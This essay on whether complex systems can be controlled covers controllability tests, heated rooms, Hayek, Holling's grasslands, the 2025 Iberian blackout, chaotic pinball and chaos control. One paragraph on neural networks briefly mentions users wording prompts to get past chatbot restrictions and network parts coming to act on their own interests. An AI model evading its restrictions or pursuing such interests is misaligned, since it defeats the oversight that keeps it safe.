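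For the system with the hidden variable, B = (1, 0) and AB = (−1, 0). Both columns lie along the x₁ axis, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. The test therefore shows that the input cannot affect x₂, provided that x₂ is in the model. Kalman's three-variable system is completely controllable, so the test would not detect its hidden part. Engineers detect that with a matching test of *observability*, which checks whether the whole state can be determined from the outputs.

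Controllability does not imply that anyone can keep a system within limits, or vice versa. Two rooms that share one heater illustrate both points. Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the heating raises each room's temperature by u degrees an hour. Suppose also, for now, that the heater can cool as well as heat and has unlimited power.

If both rooms lose a tenth of their warmth an hour, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (−0.1, −0.1), so the rank is 1. Gilbert gives a pair of identical systems like this and points out that the input can control each of them, but not independently, because it doesn't affect the difference between them. If the rooms start at the same temperature, they stay equal, so nobody can make one 18 °C and the other 22 °C. But the rule that kept one room between 18 and 22 °C will keep both there.

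If the second room instead loses a fifth of its warmth an hour, then AB = (−0.1, −0.2), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2. The right pattern of heating and cooling will bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures. A short, strong burst of heat, for example, takes both from 0 to 20 °C. But they can't both stay between 18 and 22 °C. Over a long period, heating has to balance heat loss in each room. The first room can absorb at most 2.2 degrees an hour on average without spending time above 22 °C, and the second needs at least 3.6 to avoid spending time below 18 °C. Because the heater warms both rooms equally, it can't meet both limits.

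| Two rooms with one heater | Able to reach any pair of temperatures | Able to stay between 18 and 22 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal heat loss | No | Yes |
| Second room loses heat twice as fast | Yes | No |

The assumption of unlimited power matters because the rank test puts no limits on the input. A single room with an ordinary heater and no cooler passes the test, although the heater cannot bring the room below the outdoor temperature.

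The notion has weaker and stronger versions for outputs. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) explains that output controllability in the textbook sense, the ability to bring the output to any value, is weaker than classical controllability because it concerns only the parts of the state that the output shows. To test for it, engineers multiply the matrix of B, AB and so on by the matrix that picks out the quantities of interest. The product must have the same rank as that second matrix, according to *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (2024). For the system with the hidden variable, the product is the single row (1, −1), which has rank 1, equal to the number of outputs. The system passes, so output controllability fails to account for x₂, just as the output version of the bounded-set definition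 does.

The preferred definition in *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) is stronger, requiring that some input make the output follow a whole chosen path. This reveals the problem with the two unequal rooms, since one input can't make two outputs follow independently chosen paths, such as both rooms staying at 20 °C.

Under classical controllability, the stone is clearly not controllable because it has no inputs, and nobody can pick a convenient set to change that. But the definition usually requires more control than people want. A central bank doesn't need to be able to produce 300 per cent inflation, and a pilot doesn't need to be able to fly upside down at every speed. Meeting the definition also doesn't guarantee all the control people do want, as the example of the two unequal rooms shows.

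### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues start from the person or group in control, who must be able to choose plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their full definition adds that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion. One of their example goals is to keep an office within 2 °C of 20 °C, the same band as in the room above.

Each condition in the definition excludes some outcomes. Faster-than-light travel is excluded because nobody can plausibly attain it. Someone can win a lottery without cheating, but not reliably, so a lucky win doesn't count as control. The sun will rise tomorrow whether or not anyone acts, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. What counts as plausible can change, as it did for sending people to the moon.

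Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to achieve it. A thermostat sets no goals, so the person who chooses the temperature is in control, and the thermostat is part of that person's system. An entity can also be a company, a government or a research community, and it can be part of its own system, as a teacher is in a classroom.

They hold that being in control has four aspects. The entity must be able to set goals and change them when they fail, like a job applicant who tries other employers or decides to retire early. Its system needs a working control loop, which repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides and intervenes. The system also needs *requisite variety*, enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, these must be sufficiently aligned with the entity's. A delivery company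 can't choose its drivers' goals, but it can help align them with its own by offering a bonus for prompt delivery. The company can't maximise both variety and alignment, because tighter rules leave drivers fewer ways to respond when a road is closed.

The definition correctly excludes the stone in the hollow, because its resting place is a foregone conclusion and no entity set it as a goal. The requirement that the outcome not be a foregone conclusion also rules out the owner who accepts any temperature from −7 to 22 °C. It doesn't rule out an owner who accepts −6 to 22 °C and runs the heater on the coldest day of the year. To tell a little control from a lot, one still has to compare the widths of the ranges.

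Chin and colleagues' definition describes the room that fills with carbon monoxide more usefully than the bounded-set definition does. It arranges goals in levels, from everyday operational ones up to broad ideals, and allows an entity to be in control of one goal but not of another. The household is in control of the temperature but not of its own survival, and meeting the lower-level goal no longer serves the higher one as it was supposed to. This explains what went wrong, but it doesn't help anyone discover a missing goal beforehand.

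The definition deals with the hidden variable only in part. Goals are about the world, not instrument readings, so a family that wants an intact house is not in control if the pressure in its boiler is climbing, even if the thermometer is steady. The definition is therefore correct here even if no one listed boiler pressure as a limit. But it doesn't help the family find out sooner if their control loop doesn't sense the pressure.

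The drawback of this breadth is that low standards can make control too easy to achieve, as a wide set can under the bounded-set definition. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so someone who regards success two times in three as reliable will be in control of far more than someone who demands 99 in 100. They count an entity as in control overall if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that reliably achieve them, so an entity can also stay in control by wanting little. A prisoner who has given up on everything except a daily walk might qualify. They could correctly answer that he is in control of the walk and not of leaving, but then the interesting claims are about particular goals, and each has to specify its set much as the bounded-set definition does.

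The two definitions suit different work. An engineer can prove or refute the claim that a heater keeps a room between 18 and 22 °C in given weather. No one can write equations for a political party or a school class, but it still makes sense to ask whether the party's leader or the teacher can choose sensible aims and usually achieve them.

### Why control is never absolute

Chin and colleagues define *absolute control* as complete certainty of being able to set goals and then achieve them. They argue that no entity ever has it, and give a reason for each of their four aspects. Nobody can be certain that a goal is achievable. Nobody can guarantee that a control loop is flawlessly designed or that it will run without failures. No real system can counter every possible disturbance. An entity that works through other people or organisations gives up some of its power to them.

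The bounded-set definition is compatible with this. The proof that the heater can keep the room between 18 and 22 °C is as certain as any other arithmetic, but it assumes that the heater works, the equation is accurate and the weather stays above −7 °C. Chin and colleagues deny that anyone can be certain of all those conditions, which is no objection to a guarantee that depends on them. Their argument also leaves open how likely the conditions are to hold, which can range from almost certain for a water heater to unknown for a national economy.

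An entity also doesn't need to control every part to control the whole. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to another field without controlling each sheep at every moment. More control in one place may even mean less in another, a trade-off that Di Nucci called the "control paradox" in 2020. Chin and colleagues apply it to an employer who prescribes every step of a researcher's work, and so may gain control of the working day but lose the solution the research was meant to find.

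## The case that complex systems can be steered but not controlled

### Dancing with systems

Most engineers would accept that control is never absolute, but many systems thinkers go further and deny that anyone controls a complex system at all. The best-known statement of this view comes from Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who built computer models of complex systems. In *Dancing With Systems*, Meadows (2004) recalled that she and her fellow students at MIT had expected systems analysis to make prediction and control possible.

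She came to think they had been wrong. Self-organising systems with nonlinear feedback, she wrote, are inherently unpredictable and "not controllable", and people can make one do exactly what they want "only temporarily, at best". She argued that nobody can fully understand the world or keep track of everything in it, and that science, from quantum theory to chaos theory, leaves some uncertainty that no further study can remove. She added that people don't even know what to optimise for any aim that isn't trivial.

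Meadows used "the illusion of control" to mean the belief that enough analysis and computing power will overcome these obstacles. She thought this belief was harmful because people who pretend to be in control don't learn from their mistakes, and because it hides how much they can still do. She wrote, "Systems can't be controlled, but they can be designed and redesigned." She compared this work to whitewater kayaking, skiing and gardening, which all require close attention and responding to feedback.

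Under the bounded-set definition, a kayaker who stays upright and clear of the rocks has her boat under control, even though she doesn't command the river. Meadows used "control" in a much more demanding sense, to mean making a system do just what one wants. She also moved from "unpredictable" to "not controllable" without giving an argument, although the draughty room is unpredictable in detail and still stays within its band.

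Much of her practical advice would suit a control engineer. She recommended watching how a system behaves before intervening, then taking small steps with constant monitoring. She wanted policies that change with the state of the system, and her example was a petrol tax that US President Jimmy Carter proposed when oil imports were soaring. The tax would have been proportional to the share of American oil consumption that was imported, so it would have risen with imports until demand fell or substitutes appeared, and disappeared if imports stopped. Like the rule that turns the heating down as the room warms from 18 to 22 °C, it needs no forecast. The tax never became law, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

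In the full version of the essay, Meadows also described a policy that did go ahead. From 1986, American companies had to report each plant's chemical emissions. The first figures came out in July 1988, and local newspapers printed lists of the top ten polluters. Within two years reported emissions had fallen by 40 per cent, without fines, lawsuits or required reductions. Meadows presumed that actual emissions had fallen too, and she gave no estimate of what would have happened without the law. If publicity caused even half of the fall, that was a large effect for a law that only required reporting.

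### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related case thirty years earlier in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). In that lecture, he cited *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that made Meadows widely known, as a warning of how people misuse the prestige of science.

Hayek mainly criticized the policy of maintaining full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He thought economists had accepted it because they could measure total spending and total employment, but not what he considered the true cause of unemployment, a mismatch between the pattern of demand and the pattern of jobs.

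Hayek explained the difficulty with a distinction he took from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In *unorganised complexity*, statistics can replace knowledge of the individual parts. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of gas in a flask from averages, without following a single molecule. In *organised complexity*, the outcome also depends on how particular parts connect to each other, so predicting particular events requires facts about each part. Hayek put markets in this class. A price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances, and no one person can know all of it.

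On this account, the obstacle is a lack of data rather than theory. Economists can write down equations for all the prices in an economy, and Hayek thought a computer could solve them easily if someone supplied the data, but nobody can. He pointed out that Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this mathematics, had called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could, and that sixteenth-century Spanish scholars had held that only God could know the mathematical price of a thing.

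Hayek compared predicting a complex system to predicting a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Spectators can't know these things, but anyone who knows the rules can say which kinds of moves to expect and which to rule out. He called such forecasts *pattern predictions*. They are less exact than the predictions of physics, but they are still empirical claims because they can turn out false. He concluded that people should cultivate society by providing good conditions for growth, as a gardener does for plants, rather than shape it as a craftsman shapes his material. He warned that authorities who act on knowledge they don't have will gain new powers of coercion and disrupt the market, which uses scattered knowledge better than any system people have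 designed.

This is a strong argument against setting every price centrally. It is much weaker against keeping a few totals within limits, because that task requires something close to a pattern prediction. The prediction that no player will pick up the ball rules out some events without specifying which one will happen. The bound on outdoor temperatures that the room's controller relies on does the same.

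Hayek also denied that governments could hold unemployment down for long, but for a different reason. He argued that new money draws workers into jobs that last only while the money keeps flowing, and perhaps only while it flows faster and faster. If he was right, low unemployment is like the room on a night at −10 °C, which stays within its band for some hours and then leaves it whatever the heater does. This theory of how money affects jobs could be wrong even if everything he said about scattered knowledge is correct. He admitted he could not support it with figures.

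### Cattle on the savanna

Ecologists have produced the most detailed cases. *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) begins with a concession that later admirers sometimes omit. People control the effects of weather by building houses, variation in their food supply by storing grain, and disease by hygiene and medicine, and control in such areas is "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". Problems arise when managers apply the same methods to natural systems that are complex, nonlinear and poorly understood.

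The "pathology" in their title is a loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce a system's natural variation. Holling (1996) distinguished two meanings of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineers usually measure how strongly a system resists a push away from equilibrium and how fast it returns. Ecologists of Holling's school measure how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. For the ball in two valleys, engineers would measure how fast the ball rolls back to the bottom, and ecologists would measure how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the ridge. A valley can have steep sides and a low ridge, so a system can do well on the engineers' measure and badly on the ecologists'.

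Holling's clearest case is the semi-arid grassland of eastern and southern Africa, where two groups of grasses grow. One has deep roots and survives drought and heavy grazing. The other turns sunlight into leaves more efficiently and attracts more grazing animals, but most of its mass is above ground and it suffers badly in a drought. Under natural conditions, herds of large wild herbivores grazed the land hard in bursts and then moved on. Each burst set back the leafy grasses and gave the deep-rooted ones a temporary advantage. Between bursts, the leafy grasses recovered the lead as long as the rains came. Both groups therefore survived, and the land was productive and protected against drought.

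Ranchers replaced the bursts of intense grazing with cattle, typically at a steady, moderate number, which gave the leafy grasses a constant advantage. The land became more productive in the short term, but the deep-rooted grasses declined, along with the soil and water they had helped to hold. When a drought came that the old grassland would have survived, woody shrubs took over. Holling described such changes as essentially irreversible, because the soil and the movement of water through it change as well.

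A hypothetical example shows why a rancher might not notice that a pasture has crossed a limit. Suppose deep-rooted grasses make up 50 per cent of the pasture, and steady grazing reduces their share each year to 95 per cent of what it was the year before. Suppose also that the pasture survives a drought only if their share is at least 20 per cent. After ten years the share is 30 per cent, and a drought does no lasting harm. In the eighteenth year it drops below 20 per cent, but nothing in the cattle records changes. After twenty years it is 18 per cent, and the same drought turns the pasture into scrub.

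In terms of sets, the number of cattle is an output that stays within its limits while the safe set shrinks. The deep-rooted grass corresponds to the hidden variable x₂, except that a botanist can count it. A rancher who did so could set a lower limit on its share and graze the land in bursts to stay above that limit. Holling and Meffe recommend something similar as a "Golden Rule", that managers should keep critical types and ranges of natural variation. This rule adds a minimum amount of variation to the limits a manager must stay within.

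Successfully controlling the target can also change what people do. Holling reported that fish hatcheries on the west coast of North America made salmon catches larger and more predictable. Commercial and sport fishermen responded by investing more and fishing harder, which wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry then depended on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to fall as the ocean changed. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Don't fence me in* (2015) gives the example of levees, the banks that keep rivers from flooding low land. Levees work so well that communities settle on the old floodplain, and when a river eventually breaks or tops one, the flood is far more destructive than the routine floods the levee prevented.

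The environmental scientist Michael Cox combined this account with similar ones by the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson. *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox 2016) describes a *lock-in*, in which managers treat the symptoms of an earlier intervention with further interventions. Cox quotes Scott's account of German foresters who planted a single species of conifer for timber. Birds that had nested in hollow trees lost their homes, so the foresters put up nest boxes. They also bred ant colonies and reintroduced several species of spider, but they didn't restore the mixture of trees that had supported all of these animals.

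### How far the ecological evidence reaches

Holling's cases depend on ecosystems having more than one stable state, which ecologists disputed for years. In his memoir, *A Journey of Discovery*, Holling (2006) admitted that when he first proposed the idea in 1973, the field evidence that populations flip between states was "only suggestive". In 1985 the ecologists Wayne Sousa and Joseph Connell searched published records of animal populations for signs of multiple stable states and found none. Holling replied that the records were too short. They included 45 years of data on the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers, but its boom-and-bust cycle takes 40 to 60 years, and its possible states depend on how the trees grow. A fair test would need about 150 years of yearly counts.

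That is a reasonable reply, and Holling cites later experiments on lakes and studies of coral reefs that he considers adequate tests. But if 45 years of counts are not enough to detect a second stable state, it is also hard to show that a particular forest lacks one, and a critic of management can always say that the collapse is still to come.

Holling also looked for counterexamples to his own theory, and he found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature in a narrow band, close to the temperature that would kill them, and they spend about ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals do. On his theory this ought to be a recipe for disaster. He therefore collected published figures on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive:

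| Animals | Variation in body temperature | Survivable range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold-blooded, on land | Greatest | About 40 °C wide |
| Cold-blooded, in water | Intermediate | About 30 °C wide |
| Warm-blooded | Least | About 20 °C wide |

The range of body temperatures an animal can survive shrinks as regulation tightens, and Holling concluded that reducing variation inevitably reduces resilience in the part of the system under regulation. Three groups of animals are weak evidence for "inevitably", since they differ in many other ways. Even if he was right, birds and mammals have flourished for many millions of years, and a fox can hunt on a frosty night that would leave a lizard unable to move. Tight regulation narrowed the range of body temperatures the fox can survive but widened the range of weather in which it can live. This trade-off has evidently been good for mammals, but whether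 it is good in other cases depends on how reliable the regulator is and what disturbances occur.

Cox draws a similar lesson for policy. Every form of governance involves some control, so the useful question is how much and what kind. He says that pursuing a single target can sometimes protect much else. American endangered species law, for example, often protects one indicator species in the hope that its whole habitat will survive with it, although conservationists still argue about how well this works. He does not think that handing control to local people or private owners removes the danger, because villages and corporations can also treat symptoms and get locked in.

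### The argument they share

Meadows, Hayek and the ecologists disagree about a good deal, but their arguments have a common core:

1. Anyone who tries to control a complex system works from a model that leaves out things that matter.
2. The effects of an intervention often arrive late, and a small intervention can have a large effect or a large one almost none.
3. The people, firms or species in the system change their behaviour in response to the control.
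4. So nobody can control a complex system.

The conclusion has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can control a complex system in any useful sense, even the modest sense of keeping chosen outputs within limits. In the weak form, nobody can control such a system fully, meaning that nobody can make it do exactly what they want or guarantee that it will stay within limits whatever happens. Both forms allow for *steering*, which means changing a system's likely course without fixing its exact path.

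The premises are plausible for forests, economies and cities, but the strong conclusion follows only with an extra premise, that keeping a system within limits requires a complete model of it. The room with uncertain insulation shows that this premise is false, since its heater can still keep the temperature within the band in milder weather. An incomplete model usually makes the safe set smaller. It leaves the set empty only if the omission is large enough, or if the model leaves out something like the deep-rooted grass.

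Delay works in much the same way. Dartmouth College, where Meadows taught, removed the thermostats from individual rooms to save energy and used a central computer to set the temperatures. When her office overheated, she had to phone someone across campus, who made a correction hours or days later. The correction was often too large, so she had to phone again. As far as she could tell, the main result was larger swings in temperature.

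A simple calculation reproduces her complaint. Suppose an office suddenly becomes 3 °C too warm, and someone adjusts the temperature once a day. With a thermostat on the wall, the adjustment can cancel that day's error, whereas an adjustment made by telephone responds to the previous day's error. The table shows how many degrees too warm the office is.

| Day | No delay, full correction | One day's delay, full correction | One day's delay, half correction |
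| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | −0.38 |

The correction that fixes the office temperature in one day with a thermostat makes it swing for ever with the delay of a telephone. Corrections larger than the reported error would make the swings grow, while halving the correction lets them die away. No correction can prevent the first day of discomfort, so the allowed band has to be at least 3 °C wide on the warm side. A controller facing delay therefore has to accept a wider band and act more gently, which supports Meadows's small steps but is a poor reason to give up.

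Adaptation is the hardest premise for a defender of the bounded-set definition to answer. When a city builds a motorway to relieve congestion, more people drive, and the traffic is soon as bad as before. The formal definition covers opponents only if someone lists their possible moves beforehand among the permitted disturbances, and people who adapt may do things that aren't on the list. They can also make a failure more harmful without changing the disturbances, as the families who settled behind the levees did.

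Adaptation can also keep a system within limits. During parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people grew more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell. This kept the average number of people each patient infected close to one, much as a thermostat holds a temperature, although no one had chosen that level. The same behavior also made many government policies less effective.

Some machine-learning researchers apply the whole argument to deep neural networks, the layered networks of simple computing units behind most current AI systems. A network's behaviour comes from interactions among a vast number of units, so engineers often can't trace a fault to one component, and because several parts may do the same job, removing one may change little. The comparison with economies and ecosystems is weaker on adaptation because, unlike a firm or an animal, a single unit has no interests of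 its own. Supporters reply that larger parts of a network might come to act as if they had interests, and that the people around it certainly have them, as when users look for wordings that get past a chatbot's restrictions. They recommend, among other things, training systems to have limited aims, avoiding self-reinforcing feedback, and not building some systems at all. These recommendations make sense only if the weak conclusion is true and the strong one is false.

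The argument also makes it easy to use the word "complex" carelessly. If people call a system complex because attempts to control it have failed, the strong conclusion is true by definition and gives no information about rivers or economies. If the word only describes how a system's parts interact, the conclusion is a factual claim that one good counterexample would refute. A list of failures can't establish that claim, particularly when each account ends after the first attempt. The city with the crowded motorway, for example, has learned something about its drivers and may try a toll next.

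### Do people overrate their control?

"The illusion of control" is also the name of a finding in psychology. In a 1975 paper with that title, the psychologist Ellen Langer reported selling one-dollar lottery tickets to 53 office workers. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Some workers chose their own card, and the others were given one. Every card had the same chance of winning. Before the draw, Langer's team asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and those who had been given one asked for $1.96.

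Langer thought that choosing, which does help in games of skill, made people feel they had improved their chances in a game of luck. The prices fit this explanation, but they don't measure anyone's belief about the odds. A person might think every card equally likely to win and still want more money for the one he picked, because he likes the player or would regret selling it if it won.

Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons tested the explanation in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021). They found that choosing among equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. Where it did, some participants already believed that the options differed, for example that one ticket was luckier than another, and choosing let them take the one they believed in. So some people do hold false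 beliefs about chance, but choosing doesn't seem to produce them.

The later experiments are much larger and measure the belief itself, so they seriously weaken the evidence that choice creates an illusion of control. They don't show that people generally judge their control accurately. And lotteries are a poor guide to how managers of forests and central banks judge their control, because lottery players have no control over the draw and can only overestimate it. Managers usually have some control, so they can also underestimate it.

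The ecologists' case doesn't depend on the psychology. According to Holling and Meffe, agencies that succeed at first go on to cut research and monitoring and concentrate on efficiency. Even people who aren't prone to illusions could do this after a run of good years, because those years look the same whether the safe set is holding steady or shrinking.

### A test on the European power grid

The electricity grid of continental Europe is a demanding test of the strong conclusion. It serves some 400 million people, who switch things on and off whenever they like. Its supply depends on weather, fuel prices, breakdowns and the decisions of thousands of companies. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies fully, since no one knows what all these people are about to do.

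Yet operators hold the continental European grid's frequency close to 50 cycles a second, and for most of the year it stays between 49.95 and 50.05. Frequency is a good quantity to control because it combines scattered facts about supply and demand into one number. When people use more power than the generators receive from their turbines, generators across the continent slow down slightly at once. Power stations from Portugal to Poland can measure the fall locally and raise their output automatically, without any information about who caused it. Operators have done this for decades, so the strong conclusion that complex systems cannot be controlled is false, unless its defenders say that the grid isn't complex because engineers designed it. That would also exclude many of the factories, agencies and managed forests in the critics' own examples.

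On 28 April 2025 the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. That October, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that traced the collapse to voltage rather than frequency, which grids are known for holding steady. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place, and operators have to manage it locally. In the half hour before the blackout, operators damped unusual oscillations in the Spanish grid with measures that, as a side effect, raised the voltage.

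The collapse took less than half a minute. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, near Granada. About twenty seconds later, more plants in the south and west of Spain disconnected, bringing the total loss to about two gigawatts. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further, and safety devices disconnected more plants to protect them from the high voltage. Frequency fell far only after these losses, to 48 cycles a second. Automatic systems responded by cutting off customers, which is the correct remedy for low frequency but also reduces the load on the power lines, which tends to push voltage up. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and by 12:33:24 the Iberian system had shut down.

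The blackout illustrates the critics' premises very well. Operators fixed one problem in a way that worsened another, and the effects were far out of proportion to the first loss. The panel described a cascade of rising voltages as a new kind of blackout for Europe. Despite a century of experience with grids, nobody had counted it among the likely disasters.

An engineer reading the same report will notice that operators had limits for voltage and watched it all morning, but lacked enough equipment that could act on it quickly. Many of Spain's solar and wind plants ran on a fixed setting that didn't respond to changes in voltage, although such plants can be built and operated to respond. Under the bounded-set definition, the inputs were too weak for the disturbance, and stronger inputs would have enlarged the safe set. Strengthening them is an ordinary repair to a control system, and it would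 be useless if control of the grid were an illusion.

The rest of the continent kept power, apart from a small area of France near the border. Devices cut the lines at the Pyrenees because the Iberian generators had fallen out of step with the others, and this stopped the failure from spreading. Holling had contrasted "fail-safe" designs, which engineers build not to fail, with "safe-fail" designs, which can fail without causing everything else to fail. The European grid has some of both. Operators restored power to Portugal shortly after midnight and to Spain by about four in the morning.

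## Whether chaos rules out control

Operators can hold the European grid's frequency steady partly because small disturbances to it normally die away. In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow exponentially, which gives critics of control a separate argument. Nobody can measure a system exactly, and any error in the measurement grows until the forecast is useless. It seems to follow that nobody can control such a system, because nobody can predict what it will do.

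### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, quantified this argument using a simplified table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm. The ball rolls without friction and rebounds perfectly. The player controls only the launch and tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

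Compare two launches that send the ball towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and the rebound doubles the difference. After crossing the distance L to the next disk, the paths are therefore at least

(2L/R) × d

apart, which on this table is 5d. Each further bounce multiplies the separation by at least five again. An initial error about as wide as an atom grows like this:

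| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 11 | 5 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

An error of 2.4 cm is larger than a disk's radius, so if one path hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Making the launcher more accurate adds few predictable bounces. Accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre gives about three, and a millionfold improvement adds only eight or nine more. Heninger also argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out anything better than atomic precision, which overstates its effect on such a heavy object. For an 80-gram steel ball rolling at a metre per second, a rough calculation suggests that the principle alone would allow a little over twenty bounces. But the jostling of atoms in real balls and disks also limits precision, and the argument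 holds whether the limit is twelve bounces or twenty.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) concluded in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some abilities have limits that no intelligence can exceed. They considered a "superintelligence" with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even this mind could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead, because it could not measure the starting state exactly. Weather simulations, their everyday example, do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the local climate records.

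Heninger and Johnson do not claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. In simple chaotic systems, the long-run statistics are predictable even though the system's exact path is not. They add that in some other systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also think parts of the human brain are chaotic, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

All of this is about prediction. To reach a conclusion about control, Heninger must also claim that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well.

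### Correcting the ball on its way

Readers of both posts objected to that further claim. They said the calculation describes a table on which nobody does anything after the launch, so it gives no information about the skill of a player who can act during the game. Control engineers would say that Heninger's player is using open-loop control.

Suppose instead that a robot can see the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back onto its intended path after some of the bounces. If errors grow exactly fivefold per bounce, the largest error just before each correction is:

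| Robot corrects the path | Largest error |
| --- | --- |
| After every bounce | 0.5 mm |
| After every second bounce | 2.5 mm |
| After every third bounce | 12.5 mm |
| After every fourth bounce | 62.5 mm |

If the robot makes a correction at least every third bounce, a ball aimed at the centre of a disk always hits that disk, whether the game lasts twelve bounces or twelve thousand. The robot never needs to predict more than three bounces ahead. Frequent corrections make up for its imprecise measurements, and a sharper camera would let it act less often. Fusion experiments use the same trade-off when they hold a turbulent plasma in place with fast magnetic corrections.

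Real pinball players use flippers instead of nudging robots, but they also avoid long forecasts. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He treats this as a way around the ceiling. His critics replied that this is how control usually works, and that it allows very high scores. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page to the two posts, concedes that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

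A later essay objected that if control required long forecasts, people could not carry out plans, since chaos is common and people cannot predict it either. Yet people do carry out plans. Showing that chaos leaves a superintelligence little room to outdo humans would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world worth exploiting, which chaos theory doesn't do. This reply refutes the claim that chaos blocks planning in general, but it does not address Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some particular forecasts are impossible for any mind.

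Some critics went further and argued that chaos makes control easier, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small corrections. But others pointed out that the controller has to keep watching and correcting the system, because once the corrections stop, new errors grow and the system drifts off course. A rival who also keeps watching and acting can cancel a small push before its effect grows large.

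### Holding a chaotic system to one orbit

Physicists had found a way to use this sensitivity more than thirty years before the pinball debate. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to make a chaotic system repeat a regular motion with only tiny changes to something the experimenter can adjust, such as a voltage or a magnetic field.

The method relies on *unstable periodic orbits*. These are motions that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them, as a ball exactly on a ridge top would stay there. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many of them. The path keeps passing near them and leaving again. The method has five steps:

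1. Record the state once per cycle, for example each time a swinging arm passes its lowest point. This turns a continuous motion into a list of points and a rule that leads from each point to the next.
2. Look for points that nearly repeat, which reveal the unstable periodic orbits.
3. Choose one orbit, and measure how quickly nearby paths leave it and how a small change in the adjustable quantity shifts the next point.
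4. Wait until the path comes close to the chosen orbit by itself.
5. Change the adjustable quantity slightly, by the amount that brings the next point back towards the orbit, and do this again every cycle.

For example, the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) has an unstable periodic orbit that consists of the single point ¾, since 4 × ¾ × ¼ = ¾. The rule's slope there is −2, so a value close to ¾ moves to the other side at each step and ends up about twice as far away.

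Suppose the controller can adjust the number at the front of the rule, which is normally 4. Near ¾, x(1 − x) is about 0.1875, so raising the front number by q raises the next value by about 0.1875q. If x is above ¾ by a small amount e, the next value would fall below ¾ by 2e. To cancel this, the controller raises the front number by 2e/0.1875, or about 10.7e. If it can change the front number by at most 0.1, it must leave the number at 4 until x comes within about 0.009 of ¾.

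Suppose the path has just arrived at 0.755:

| Step | Without corrections | With corrections | Front number applied next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7550 | 0.7550 | 4.053 |
| 1 | 0.7399 | 0.7498 | 3.997 |
| 2 | 0.7698 | 0.7500 | 4.000 |
| 3 | 0.7088 | 0.7500 | 4.000 |
| 4 | 0.8255 | 0.7500 | 4.000 |
| 5 | 0.5761 | 0.7500 | 4.000 |
| 6 | 0.9768 | 0.7500 | 4.000 |

Once the path is on the orbit, the corrections almost vanish and the controller only has to cancel noise. But from a typical starting value, the path takes roughly 150 steps on average to come within range, and a controller allowed only a tenth of the change would wait about ten times as long. During the wait the path wanders over the whole interval, so the method is no use to someone who needs x to stay between 0.7 and 0.8 from the start.

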